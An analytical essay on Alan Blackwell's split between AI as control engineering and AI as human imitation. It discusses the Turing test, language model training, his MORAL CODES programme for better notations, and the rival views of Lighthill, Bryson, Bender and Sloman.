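# Alan Blackwell's distinction between AI as control engineering and AI as human imitation

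## What Blackwell means by two kinds of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that seem to require intelligence when people do them. Alan Blackwell, Professor of Interdisciplinary Design at the University of Cambridge, thinks the name covers two projects that people should distinguish. One is control engineering, the design of machines that measure a quantity and act to keep it near a target, as thermostats and autopilots do. The other is human imitation, building machines that behave like people or pass for them.

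Blackwell worked in industry before becoming an academic and still describes himself as an engineer. He has drawn the distinction in several essays and in *Moral Codes: Designing Alternatives to AI* (MIT Press, 2024). He does not always draw it in the same place, so a machine that counts as control engineering in one version can be grouped with chatbots in another.

### From a cement plant to a Cambridge chair

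Blackwell trained as a control engineer in New Zealand and took a second undergraduate major in philosophy and comparative religion. In 1983 he made his first visual programming language, for specifying the control of a cement batching plant in Wellington, according to the biography in a conference notice for his book launch (VLHCC, *Moral Codes*, 2024). Blackwell recalls in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* (2025) that AI appealed to him because engineering and philosophy could coexist in it. Peter Andreae, who supervised his research degree in AI, had just spent twelve years at the AI Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had brought home a suitcase of its technical memos. By his own account, Blackwell became New Zealand's first AI engineer when there was little demand for one there.

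So he moved to Britain and joined Cambridge Consultants, an engineering consultancy owned by the American firm Arthur D. Little. There he designed a real-time expert system for responding to emergencies on the London Underground. An expert system is a program that applies explicit rules, which its builders usually get from specialists. Blackwell believes the system is still in use, and VLHCC says the emergency software is on the trains of the Central and Jubilee lines. He remembers the work as ordinary, and writes that "the job of a consultant engineer is to make things work." Although his job title included the term AI, his days differed little from those at his earlier software company, or from his father's as manager of an engineering consultancy in Wellington.

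In 1990 Blackwell proposed a self-steering, solar-powered lawnmower, which he called an "electric sheep". The company's venture team cancelled the project because it worried that someone might steal the mower.

Blackwell went on to lead the design of programming languages for non-specialists at Hitachi's software centre in Europe, then left to do a PhD in Cambridge. He had decided that the main obstacle to his AI products was that their makers did not understand the people who would use them, and that better algorithms would not have helped much. This partly explains why the alternative he offers in *Moral Codes* is better notations for telling computers what to do, rather than just more automation.

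### A heater and a judge

A heated room is enough to show what control engineers do (the example is an illustration, not one of Blackwell's). Suppose the room is at 17°C and the target is 20°C. The heater gives 0.5 kilowatts for every degree of error, where the error is the target minus the measured temperature *T*:

power in kW = 0.5 × (20 − *T*)

At 17°C the error is 3 degrees and the heater gives 1.5 kW. The room warms to 18°C, the sensor registers the change, and the power drops to 1 kW. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the system uses the measured result of one action to correct the next. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it gives the same 1.5 kW whether the window is open or shut.

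The simple rule leaves the room colder than the target. Suppose it is 8°C outside and the room loses 0.1 kW for each degree it is warmer than outside. At 18°C the room loses 1 kW and the heater supplies 1 kW, so the temperature stays 2 degrees below the target. If the engineer raises the heater's response to 2 kW per degree, the shortfall shrinks to about 0.6 of a degree, though a strong response combined with a slow sensor can make the temperature swing up and down. Engineers usually remove the shortfall altogether by adding a term that grows for as long as any error lasts. Every step of this reasoning is in degrees and kilowatts, and success is measured by the remaining error, which anyone can check with a thermometer.

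The general method of control engineering is older than the name AI. *Artificial Intelligence, The Very Ideas*, a set of notes on the philosopher John Haugeland, defines it as building a system that measures its own output, detects any error and compensates for it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of such systems cybernetics. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* recounts that he came to it through wartime work on a device to track an enemy aircraft, predict its path and keep a gun on it.

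Human imitation is judged by a different test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. As *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out, he expected the successful machine to be one that learns.

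Later writers often turn the forecast into a pass mark. The blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters*, for example, describes the usual test as a five-minute conversation in which the machine must fool 30% of its judges, and treats this as a very weak hurdle. The figure is lower than perfect imitation would produce, because judges who could find no difference between the two players would be guessing and would be wrong half the time.

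Both kinds of AI can be measured with a number, but the two numbers record different things. The heater's number describes the room, whereas the Turing test's number is how often the judge makes a mistake. Improving the machine raises that number, but so does finding (or producing) a less discerning judge. In the announcement of *Moral Codes* that McCarty (2023) posted to a mailing list for scholars of the digital humanities, Blackwell says more bluntly that the easiest way to pass the test is to make humans more stupid. A faulty thermometer can also make a heater run wrongly, but an engineer who suspects the thermometer can check it against another instrument, while a judge of humanness can only be checked against another judge.

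*Passed the Turing Test* defends Turing's test on the ground that intelligence has no accepted definition, so people will end up judging machines by the tasks they can perform. On that view, conversation is one more task. Blackwell could reply that most tasks have a result somebody wants for its own sake, such as a warm room or a train that stops safely, whereas passing the Turing test results in a judge's error, which people hardly ever want for its own sake.

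Blackwell (2024) says in *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge*, a draft workshop paper, that recent advances have "largely met" Turing's challenge, so his case does not depend on machines failing the test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three positions in the dispute: language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, they have passed but are not intelligent, or they have not passed. Blackwell rejects an inference that some people draw from the test. In *Moral Codes*, he writes that they treat it as an engineering prediction that today's learning algorithms will develop subjective, human-like thought as they become more powerful. Their goal is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. Blackwell finds the prediction hard to justify on technical grounds, and repeats a joke that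 compares it to expecting an aeroplane to eventually lay an egg if aeroplanes are made to fly fast enough.

The dispute centres on language models, and how they are trained bears on which of Blackwell's two kinds of AI they belong to. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its developers run text through it with the next word hidden (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The model gives a probability to every candidate, and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. If the text runs "the kettle has just" and the model gave "boiled" a probability of 0.20, the adjustment might raise it to 0.21. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any passage much as a person might have. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and receives a score for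 each. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to predict those people's choices, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Text prediction thus rewards likeness to human writing, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever the developers have chosen to score, which can be a person's approval or something closer to a physical measurement, such as the temperature of a room.

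### Three versions of the line

Blackwell sets out the distinction in *The two kinds of artificial intelligence, or how not to confuse objects and subjects* (Blackwell, 2023), a short comment in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* that grew out of a conversation with the journal's editor. He begins with two ambitions that AI researchers have held at once. One is to advance the scientific study of humanity, a search for self-knowledge in which people study themselves as subjects, beings with a point of view. The other is to advance the study of computing machines as what the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a "science of the artificial", work that has become associated with mechanical, quantified objectivity. Blackwell argues that the two are not easily reconciled and that AI researchers have given too little attention to the difference. He thinks journalists, investors and philosophers have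 also spent too little time finding out what AI engineers are mechanically trying to do, so subjective questions get confused with objective ones. He presents this as the complement of an argument by Philip Agre, an AI researcher at MIT who had accused his colleagues of doing philosophy covertly.

This version sorts AI by purpose, as James Lighthill had done in Britain in 1973, which is not quite the same as separating control from imitation. A psychologist who programs a model of human memory to learn how memory works is studying people as subjects, but is not trying to fool anyone. The word "objective" also does little by itself to separate the two, because even a thoroughly imitative machine learning program has an objective function, the formula whose value training raises or lowers. *Objective functions*, another Blackwell essay, takes its title from this term and examines the new methods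 of machine learning with attention to the subjectivities in them.

The announcement that McCarty posted in the same year has a more colourful version, which contrasts engineering with literature. On this account, all software consists of representations. Programming languages are representations that specialists use to solve engineering problems, but the ambition of AI has been to represent human beings, in the tradition of Pygmalion's statue, Frankenstein's creature and the clockwork automata of the eighteenth century. AI of this kind is "a work of literature rather than a branch of science". Here too Blackwell distinguishes the two kinds by purpose, and adds the jibe about stupid humans as a remark on how success is measured.

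The other side of Blackwell's distinction has changed, though. In the essay on objects and subjects it was the study and construction of machines, and now it is code, which people can read, alter and use to give instructions. The acronym MORAL CODES, Blackwell's name for his design programme, ends with "Control Over Digital Expression". Control here means a person's command over a computer. Control engineers use the word for a system that measures something and adjusts it towards a target, as the heater's loop does even with nobody in the room. A person can have full command of a word processor that measures nothing and has no target. Blackwell cares about both kinds of control, and his career explains why, but an argument for one doesn't necessarily support the other.

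In his October 2025 essay on two cultures, Blackwell contrasts "descriptive" with "reactive" strategies in engineering. People who follow a descriptive strategy analyse a problem, write it down in a formal notation and build from the specification, as the makers of expert systems did in the 1980s. People who follow a reactive strategy connect the machine directly to a stream of data and expect intelligence to emerge from observation and imitation, without explicit symbols. Blackwell names the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the statistician Leo Breiman as advocates of this approach. He places large language models on the reactive side and calls them "purely imitative" at a technical level. He worries that, because their output looks like symbolic description, people may come to treat it as a specification that somebody has thought through.

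This division is by method, and it doesn't line up with the others. The heater in the example reacts to a stream of measurements and contains no description of the room beyond one number and a target. Its method is closer to the language model's than to the expert system's, although it doesn't resemble a person. Blackwell's own idea, the electric sheep, is an even better example. He says it was greatly influenced by Brooks's robots, which got about with very little internal symbolism. The sheep's purpose was plain engineering, and its success could have been measured by how much grass it left uncut. An expert system, by contrast, can use a descriptive method while its makers aim to reproduce the decisions of a human specialist. Blackwell doesn't treat description as inherently better, and warns that standard systems of description can flatten indigenous and other local forms of knowledge.

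None of the three versions sorts AI by its measure of success, though that may be the easiest test to apply. Sorting by purpose requires knowing what the builders intended, and they often intend several things. One can find their measure of success by looking at what they count. This test would also help with a problem Blackwell met when he asked academic publishers to define the AI they proposed to regulate. Some pointed him to official definitions so broad that they included the thermostat on his home boiler.

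In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Blackwell remarks that the excitement over cybernetics subsided into what engineers of his generation called "adaptive closed loop control", and has now returned under the name of reinforcement learning. An adaptive controller changes its own rule as well as its output. If the room kept settling 2 degrees short, an adaptive heater would raise its rate of 0.5 kW per degree by itself. Reinforcement learning also works this way, since it uses a measured score to change the rule that picks the next action. Blackwell mentions this history in passing and does not argue for it. If he is right, though, developers now use a control engineering technique to train the systems that he calls purely imitative in the body of the essay, so the two kinds of AI cannot be separated by method.

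## Blackwell's case that imitation drives hype and misplaced priorities

Blackwell can accept that the two kinds of AI share techniques and still object to human imitation as a goal. One of his objections concerns the machines, which he thinks people misinterpret, and the other concerns the companies that sell them. Someone could accept either objection and reject the other.

### Names that change nothing

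Blackwell's argument starts with vocabulary and builds on the work of Philip Agre, who left AI to become a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) discusses the habit of giving parts of a program names such as REASON, DECIDE and GOAL. He concedes to critics that the relation of these symbols to human reasoning and deciding is "suggestive at best". In the heater described earlier, an engineer could rename the target in the rule DESIRE and the measured temperature FEELING, and the heater would still give 1.5 kW at 17°C. But a paper about the heater could then describe it as a machine that acts to bring its feelings into line with its desires.

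Agre didn't think his colleagues were lying. He writes that the purpose of AI in practice was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", that is, words for aims, beliefs and other states of mind. A word like "planning" therefore had two uses. In programs it had a narrow formal definition, usually a data structure that worked much like a program, but researchers also applied it to any purposeful human behaviour. They were proud of a program that "planned" a shopping trip partly because of the word's everyday meaning, and a made-up word would have been less satisfying. Anyone who denied that people plan in the narrow sense then seemed to be denying that human behaviour has any order at all. Agre says this made alternatives very hard to think of, and that he was stuck in the same way for years.

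One part of Agre's history is awkward for Blackwell, because control systems were among the first machines described in this vocabulary. Researchers who came back from the Second World War liked gun trackers because they could describe a tracker as pursuing goals and anticipating the future. In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published an influential theory of plans in which a simple feedback loop counted as a plan. So engineers can give up imitating people and still talk as if the machines had minds.

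The argument also needs some adjusting for language models. Agre was writing about names that programmers typed into their code. Developers now use "reasoning" for the text that some models produce before they answer. The word may still suggest too much, but the text it refers to does affect the answer.

### Faster aeroplanes

If people already describe a program as reasoning, they will easily take better performance as a step towards a mind. They then count success in control engineering as progress in human imitation, or the reverse. For example, an investor who sees a program translate a contract may conclude that human-like thought will soon follow, while a user who enjoys a chatbot's company may trust it to translate a contract.

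Blackwell's main example is the forecast of AGI. He attacks a version that includes emotion, social skills and consciousness, and jokes that the forecast is like expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they fly faster. Flying faster is a real achievement, but it is unrelated to laying eggs, so measuring an aeroplane's speed gives no evidence that it will lay them.

The joke is a strong objection to forecasts of conscious machines, because nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a language model is halfway to consciousness, and a higher score on some other test doesn't supply one. Social skill is different, because it shows in behaviour that people can test, and further training has improved much of that behaviour. AGI, in the sense of a machine able to do most intellectual work, is more like social skill. Forecasting it is like forecasting that aeroplanes would carry more passengers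 further, which they came to do, so the joke is a weak objection to that forecast.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks draws a different lesson from the history of flight. Lord Kelvin and others doubted that heavier-than-air flight was possible, probably because so many attempts had failed despite seeming to have enough lift and engine power. According to Brooks, these sceptics had overlooked the need to develop control of flight, and the Wright brothers succeeded because they worked on it. Blackwell could welcome the point that more power didn't help, but it suits him less that the sceptics were proved wrong once somebody worked on the right problem. Brooks asks whether AGI might likewise be one change of perspective away. Blackwell's joke can't rule that out, because it is only an argument against one reason for expecting AGI.

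Blackwell's scepticism also comes from his professional experience. In an April 2025 blog post for the Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology, he calls AI a brand dating from the 1950s that has always promised magic, science fiction or snake oil. He recalls that he and other engineers working on AI in the 1990s put up with its promoters without believing them.

### Duller judges

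The Turing test measures imitation, but Blackwell complains that a machine can score higher because its judges have got worse. A large experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), helps to show how justified this complaint is.

Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the person. Some participants were students at the university and others were recruited online. The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa 3.1 from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's remarks back into questions. In some games the experimenters told GPT-4.5 or LLaMa to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses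 slang.

| Program | Persona? | How often judges chose it as the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

These percentages don't measure general ability. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without further training, and ELIZA, which can do almost nothing except converse, scored about as well as GPT-4o.

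The results also varied with the judges. Students chose LLaMa with the persona 45% of the time, and online recruits chose it 65% of the time. This is the closest the experiment comes to supporting Blackwell directly, though the human players came from the same two groups, so the online players may simply have been less convincing as people. GPT-4.5's score of 73% is odder because it is well above the 50% that guessing would give. The judges must have seen a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their mistaken idea of how people type better than the people did.

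None of this shows that AI is making anyone more stupid. To test that, researchers would have to keep the machine the same and compare judges before and after long use of chatbots, which might well make the judges sharper. Blackwell's remark is easier to defend as a point about incentives. A company whose only goal is to pass the test gains as much from a careless judge as from a better machine.

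Passing the Turing test shows that a program can take a stranger's place in a short chat without the other person noticing, which matters to anyone worried about fraud. Jones and Bergen treat the test as a measure of human-likeness and only indirectly of intelligence. It doesn't show much about how the program produced its replies. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass by looking up a stored, sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. This may not have bothered Turing, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion.

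Blackwell has also tried something like the test on a publisher. A fairly new academic publisher had invited him to join an editorial board or edit a special issue, and he sent back a proposal written by a language model, saying it was by a friend. The publisher was enthusiastic and asked to meet the friend. Blackwell explained what he had done, suggested that the journal might use AI for its editorial work, and seems to have been dropped from the mailing list. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that dull judges are more likely to result from poor incentives than from a decline in human intelligence, since a publisher that wants more special issues has little reason to read a proposal closely.

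### Text that sounds right

In *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, a November 2023 blog post about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, Blackwell also argues that nothing in the process of imitating text checks whether it is true. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is and tries to hide it. Blackwell agrees with Brooks's remark that ChatGPT "just makes up stuff that sounds good", and explains that it sounds good because it imitates text from the internet and makes things up because there is randomness in how it predicts the next word. He also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's worry that chatbots will become extremely persuasive without being intelligent.

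The technical claim is correct about text prediction taken alone. If most sentences in the training text that name Australia's capital gave it as Sydney, training would make "Sydney" the more probable next word, and nothing in the procedure would check this against a map. Much writing is accurate, so a good predictor often produces true sentences, but it does so because they are common. Reinforcement learning can change this, since developers can score answers for being right. Blackwell's charge therefore fits the text-prediction stage of training better than it fits a finished model, though how far reinforcement learning has changed this by 2026 is a separate question.

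The word "bullshitter" is also an odd fit for a language model. Frankfurt was describing an attitude, and a program that has no attitudes lacks concern for truth only in the sense that any object does. Calling the model a bullshitter describes it as if it had a mind, which is the habit Agre had described. The charge is more justified against people who publish the text without caring whether it is true.

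Blackwell expects language models to have their greatest economic effect by automating what the anthropologist David Graeber called bullshit jobs, which even the people doing them think are pointless. When a science policy newsletter asked for a more scholarly version of the post, he had Anthropic's language model Claude write it. A human copy editor then made more than 100 changes and, according to Blackwell, spent more time on the article than its credited author had.

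### Inequality and attention

Whether a model is truthful does not determine who owns it or profits from it, so Blackwell's claims about business need their own evidence. In the April 2025 post *AI is a Business Model, not a Technology*, he imagines that a client in the 1990s had asked him to engineer an AI system that would maximise inequality. He would first have used the open conventions of hypertext, the linked documents from which the web grew, to collect other people's work for free. Next he would have put that work into a neural network, the type of adjustable program used for language models, so that nobody could trace the original owners. Finally he would have moved the computing from personal machines to data centres the client owned, and sold the results back to the people who had supplied the material. Blackwell writes that he never saw such a specification, but that "we seem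 to have got the kind of AI they asked for."

The thought experiment is effective because every step is ordinary engineering and none requires bad intent. It doesn't establish that AI has increased inequality, and Blackwell gives no figures for this. Little of the design depends on imitating people. Collecting human writing does, but a company selling route planning or weather forecasts could also centralise its computers and keep its methods secret. The data centres are a commercial choice, since people can run smaller language models on their own machines.

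By 2026 Blackwell's main concern had moved to attention. *Conversations With, Among, and About Machines* (Blackwell, 2026) estimates that each of us has "a billion or so" seconds of conscious attention in a lifetime. Blackwell calls one second a nanosoul, a billionth of a soul, and suggests, partly as satire, that we use this unit to count what technology companies take from us. If a chatbot holds each of a billion users for five seconds longer than a well-designed screen would have, it has consumed about five lifetimes. He finds it ironic that researchers hope to create machine consciousness by monitoring and imitating the conversations of conscious people. He calls that hope, and the hope of AGI, "cruel misdirections" from the business models that pay for the work. A post of 18 June 2026 on the blog of the Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology, *Would you sell your (nano)soul?*,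 adds that AI researchers love discussing the ethics of machine consciousness although humans have consciousness too. He now objects to the forecast of conscious machines more because it distracts people from what is happening to them than because it is technically unsound.

By the same calculation, however, a chatbot that saves each user ten seconds would save ten lifetimes in total. Blackwell says that conversational products often make tasks slower than older search engines and graphical screens did, but he doesn't provide the measurements his argument needs.

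His explanation of the harm also fits badly with the distinction between imitation and control. He compares chatbots with Spotify's playlists and YouTube's recommendations, which he says are meant to keep customers engaged. A company that measures how long people stay and adjusts its product to keep that number high is running a closed feedback loop, as a thermostat does. This is control engineering, and it can influence people without resembling a person. The fault here is in the company's choice of target.

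### MORAL CODES and the case for notation

Blackwell also argues that more effort should go into notations, which include programming languages, diagrams and any other system of marks people use to tell a machine what to do. According to the announcement that McCarty posted, people must be able to give computers instructions, understand what the computers are doing and change them on their own terms. Blackwell's programme for this is MORAL CODES, which stands for More Open Representations, Access to Learning, and Control Over Digital Expression. The literary scholar Christopher Newfield, whom the education technologist Stephen Downes quotes, explains that the first part lets people exchange information, the second lets them acquire it and the third lets them express it.

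One of the book's examples is Smalltalk, a programming language that Alan Kay and colleagues developed at Xerox's research centre in California in the 1970s. Its windows and menus were themselves written in Smalltalk, so a user could open the code behind a window and change it while it ran. Kay writes in *The Early History Of Smalltalk* that he cared about personal computing as an "amplifier for human reach", and that "we haven't got there yet".

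If a household's heating schedule ran in such a system, a resident who wanted the bedroom cooler at night could open the schedule, find the line that sets the target to 20°C and change it to 17°C after ten o'clock. The representation is open because she can read that line. She has access to learning because she can make one small change and see what it does, which is how most people pick up a notation. She has control because she doesn't have to wait for the manufacturer to add a night button. A chatbot would probably make the bedroom cooler if she asked, but unless it showed her the new rule, she couldn't tell whether the bathroom would be cold as well.

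Blackwell's 2026 paper gives a more general reason for preferring notation. People can read a diagram in any order and use the same one to look up a detail, find a fault, teach a student or try out a new arrangement. Conversation comes one turn at a time, and its words are often ambiguous. He sees the chatbot as a return to the command line, where users type an instruction and wait for a reply. Notations also help engineers think and argue about a machine before anyone builds it.

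Sources differ in how much prominence they give this argument. In *Moral Codes*, eleven of the fifteen chapter titles contain some form of the word "code". New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"*, the page for an interview about the book, combines the two halves of his case, saying that the world needs "less AI and better programming languages". For Embedded's podcast interview *Conversation Is a Kind of Music*, the hosts list the "lurking dangers" of language models first, then the magical nature of AI, and then the future of interacting with computers. The summaries are the hosts' own, but a listener could easily take Blackwell for a critic of chatbots with a secondary interest in programming languages, when in the book it is closer to the reverse. His latest plans are even further from chatbots. He hopes to study new notations with philosophers and artists, some at a Yorùbá-speaking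 cultural organisation in Nigeria and others at a Māori-speaking institution in New Zealand.

The claim about priorities is harder to support than the case for notation. To show that imitation draws effort away, Blackwell would need some reason to think that the money and people now devoted to chatbots would otherwise have gone to better programming languages. Investors who hope for AGI may have no interest in those languages, and people may not want to learn them. Downes's review expresses doubt that programming skills will spread in the United States, since most American adults don't read a single book in a year.

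Blackwell's 2026 paper opens with Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century and was bitter that engineers ignored his notation for describing machines. The engineer Franz Reuleaux replied in 1875 that the notation was at fault, not the public. Blackwell would presumably say that commercial interests are a large part of the trouble today, but it is also a defect in a notation if few people are willing to learn it. Language models might help with that defect by drafting code that a person can then read and change. Blackwell allows for the possibility in *Moral Codes*, which has a chapter called "How Can Stochastic Parrots Help Us Code?", after a critical nickname for language models.

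## Others who divide AI, and those who reject the division

Another Cambridge academic, James Lighthill, divided AI along these lines before Blackwell. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked Lighthill, the university's Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to people in the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted their work by its long-term motives into categories A, B and C, and found promise only in A and C.

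### Lighthill's three categories

Category A is advanced automation, the use of machines to replace people for specific purposes such as reading typed characters, translating documents or assembling products. Lighthill thought its closest relatives were computer science and control engineering, and that it should meet the same high standards as earlier automation. Landing a large aircraft takes intricate skill, but Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic system that did it better than human pilots. The Air Registration Board certified the system after demanding evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. By comparison, AI's attempts to recognise speech looked expensive and weak.

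Category C is the use of computers to study the central nervous system. A researcher might write a program that models how people remember what they have just seen, then compare its performance with experimental data. Lighthill credited such work with helping psychologists discard theories that "simply cannot be made to work".

The B in category B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant a device that mimics some human functions without replacing people in any useful activity, such as a computer with a camera and an arm that stacks coloured blocks. Supporters of category B expected it to supply ideas to both automation and brain research, but Lighthill concluded that it was failing as a bridge between them. Even the hand-eye coordination of an octopus was proving very difficult to engineer.

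Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as items are added. Ten facts can form about a thousand different groups, and thirty facts can form more than a billion, so a program that searches blindly for the relevant group soon runs out of time. The programs that handled this growth did so because their makers had built in detailed human knowledge of one narrow subject. He expected AI to break up within twenty-five years, with category A moving closer to its industrial users and category C to psychology and neurobiology.

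Category A is close to Blackwell's control engineering, and category B to his human imitation. The two men also give imitation some of the same precursors. Lighthill mentions Frankenstein and the medieval homunculus. Blackwell's list includes Pygmalion, whereas Lighthill suspected that robot builders' feelings were "pseudomaternal rather than Pygmalion-like". The main difference is Lighthill's category C, which gives a separate and respectable place to scientists who imitate a mental process to find out how it works. Blackwell's 2023 essay recognises self-knowledge as one of AI's ambitions, but his contrast between engineering and imitation either groups these scientists with the makers of chatbots or leaves them out.

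Blackwell and Lighthill also object to imitation for different reasons. Lighthill complained that it didn't work, so a machine that conversed well about everything would have refuted much of his argument. Blackwell still objects, even though he accepts that machines have largely met Turing's challenge.

Lighthill admired a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that discussed a simulated table-top of blocks, moved them on command and queried ambiguous or impossible instructions. But he valued it mainly as a contribution to the study of how people use language, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to stop anyone extending its methods to wider subjects. He reported a general view that no system would learn to handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. That prediction was roughly correct, though systems did learn to do so in the twenty-first.

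In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) suggests that Lighthill's report came from a broader view of science, in which the best research is tied to practical problems. Anyone who holds that view is likely to be critical of research that uses toy blocks. Agar adds that the Research Council gave Lighthill initial guidance.

The Council printed the survey with comments from its critics in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). One of them was Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, who was still angry seventeen years later. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Michie describes a "shotgun divorce" between AI's cognitive scientists and its knowledge engineers. He wrote that what Lighthill had called a bridge was the living head and body that joined the two wings.

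The history of expert systems supports Michie. Many of them run on if-then rules, a formalism that goes back to the logician Emil Post. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such rules to model human problem solving, and engineers later built commercial products with them. Blackwell's emergency system for the London Underground was an expert system, so his own most practical AI work probably owes something to research on how people think.

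### Bryson's complementary goals

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about AI regulation, also finds two projects in the field but sees less conflict between them. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson (2020) describes one as using psychology to understand computing better and the other as using computing to understand psychology better. She argues that progress on one often helps the other because brains and machines are under the same physical constraints. If an engineer splits a job between two computers, it takes a little over half the time but slightly more energy, because dividing the work and combining the results also take time and energy. No brain or machine has enough of either to think of everything, so both rely on the results of earlier computation.

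Blackwell says the two perspectives are hard to reconcile. He and Bryson can both be right, since a finding about memory may help engineers even if they disagree with psychologists about what counts as an explanation.

Bryson's view of human likeness is close to Blackwell's. She defines intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time, a definition that doesn't refer to people and would count even a heater as very slightly intelligent. She argues that AI can't replicate a human being, and that a rat or a cow shares more of our bodily experience than anything made of metal and silicon will. She also wants machines to allow "the expression of the mutable intentions of their human operators", an aim similar to Blackwell's in *Moral Codes*.

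But her remedy depends less on the user. Bryson wants developers to keep records of how they designed, trained and tested a system, so that courts and regulators can hold the right people responsible. She compares this to a company audit, in which auditors look for evidence that people followed proper procedure and don't examine anyone's synapses. For the household heating schedule, a good log would show who set the bedroom to 17°C and when. Blackwell would want the resident to be able to read the rule and change it herself.

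### Bender's objection to the name

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, so there is no single thing to divide. It is now applied to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces, recommend films and generate text. She says it was a marketing term from the beginning. John McCarthy coined it for a proposal to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to Bender, he needed a name that would cover varied research, appeal to the funder and distance the work from Wiener's cybernetics. If so, a distinction between AI and the science of control is as old as the name, though the founders counted all their own work as AI.

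Bender explains in more detail than Blackwell how imitation feeds hype. Readers make sense of a sentence by asking what its author must have meant, so they reflexively imagine a mind behind the words, even when a machine produced them. Companies then use the shared name "AI" to make unrelated products seem as intelligent as a chatbot appears to be. Readers don't need to be stupid to be taken in this way, so Bender's explanation is kinder to them than Blackwell's joke about the Turing test, and probably more accurate.

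She is also stricter about language than Blackwell, who says that ChatGPT makes things up. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to saying that a program makes up facts, or even makes mistakes, because such words hide the difference between "probabilistic automation systems" and human thought.

Giving up imitation wouldn't satisfy Bender either. She condemns, for example, a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which processes data about families for the child welfare service and doesn't imitate a person. She objects that the data don't reflect the families' actual experience and that such systems help to separate families. The tool's purpose is practical automation, the half of AI that Blackwell prefers, so his distinction offers little protection against it.

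Bender leaves room for Lighthill's category C. She adopts Iris van Rooij and colleagues' distinction between using computer models to test theories of the mind and "makeism", the belief that people can explain the mind by remaking it. For example, a psychologist can model memory without assuming that the model remembers anything. Blackwell could use this distinction to separate imitation as a scientific tool from imitation as a product.

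Bender's argument is weakest where she says that AI's various functions belong to separate, purpose-built systems. This is true of a protein predictor and a face matcher, but one language model can translate a letter, write a program and discuss chess. The name "AI" may still cover too much, but some of what it covers is a single technology with many uses.

### Minds as control systems

Blackwell published his 2023 essay as a "Comment", a genre the journal had just revived to provoke responses, but no one seems to have replied directly. Downes's doubts about *Moral Codes*, mentioned earlier, are about whether people will learn to program, not whether AI is two things. The best arguments against dividing AI come from people who were answering Lighthill or defending their own theories.

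John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objects that Lighthill's three categories leave out AI's main scientific subject, problem solving in general, studied apart from its applications and its biology. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and a researcher who asks why is neither automating a job nor modelling a brain. This objection is less damaging to Blackwell's 2023 essay, which has a place for the study of computing machines, than to his later contrast between engineering and imitation, which has no obvious place for such a researcher.

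Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, accepts in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* that some people in the field want useful machines and others want to understand minds. But he says their tasks overlap considerably, because both groups have to build working systems to test their ideas.

Sloman's 1993 position paper *The Mind as a Control System* makes the bolder claim that explaining a mind means describing how it controls itself, and that building a robot means designing something of the same general kind. He begins with a thermostat, which has one internal state that follows the temperature and another that the user sets with a knob. He calls the first "belief-like" and the second "desire-like". He uses these labels to describe what the states do, and thinks it silly to argue about whether the thermostat really has desires.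 On his account, a mind has many such states, some with far more structure than a single number, and it can acquire new ones.

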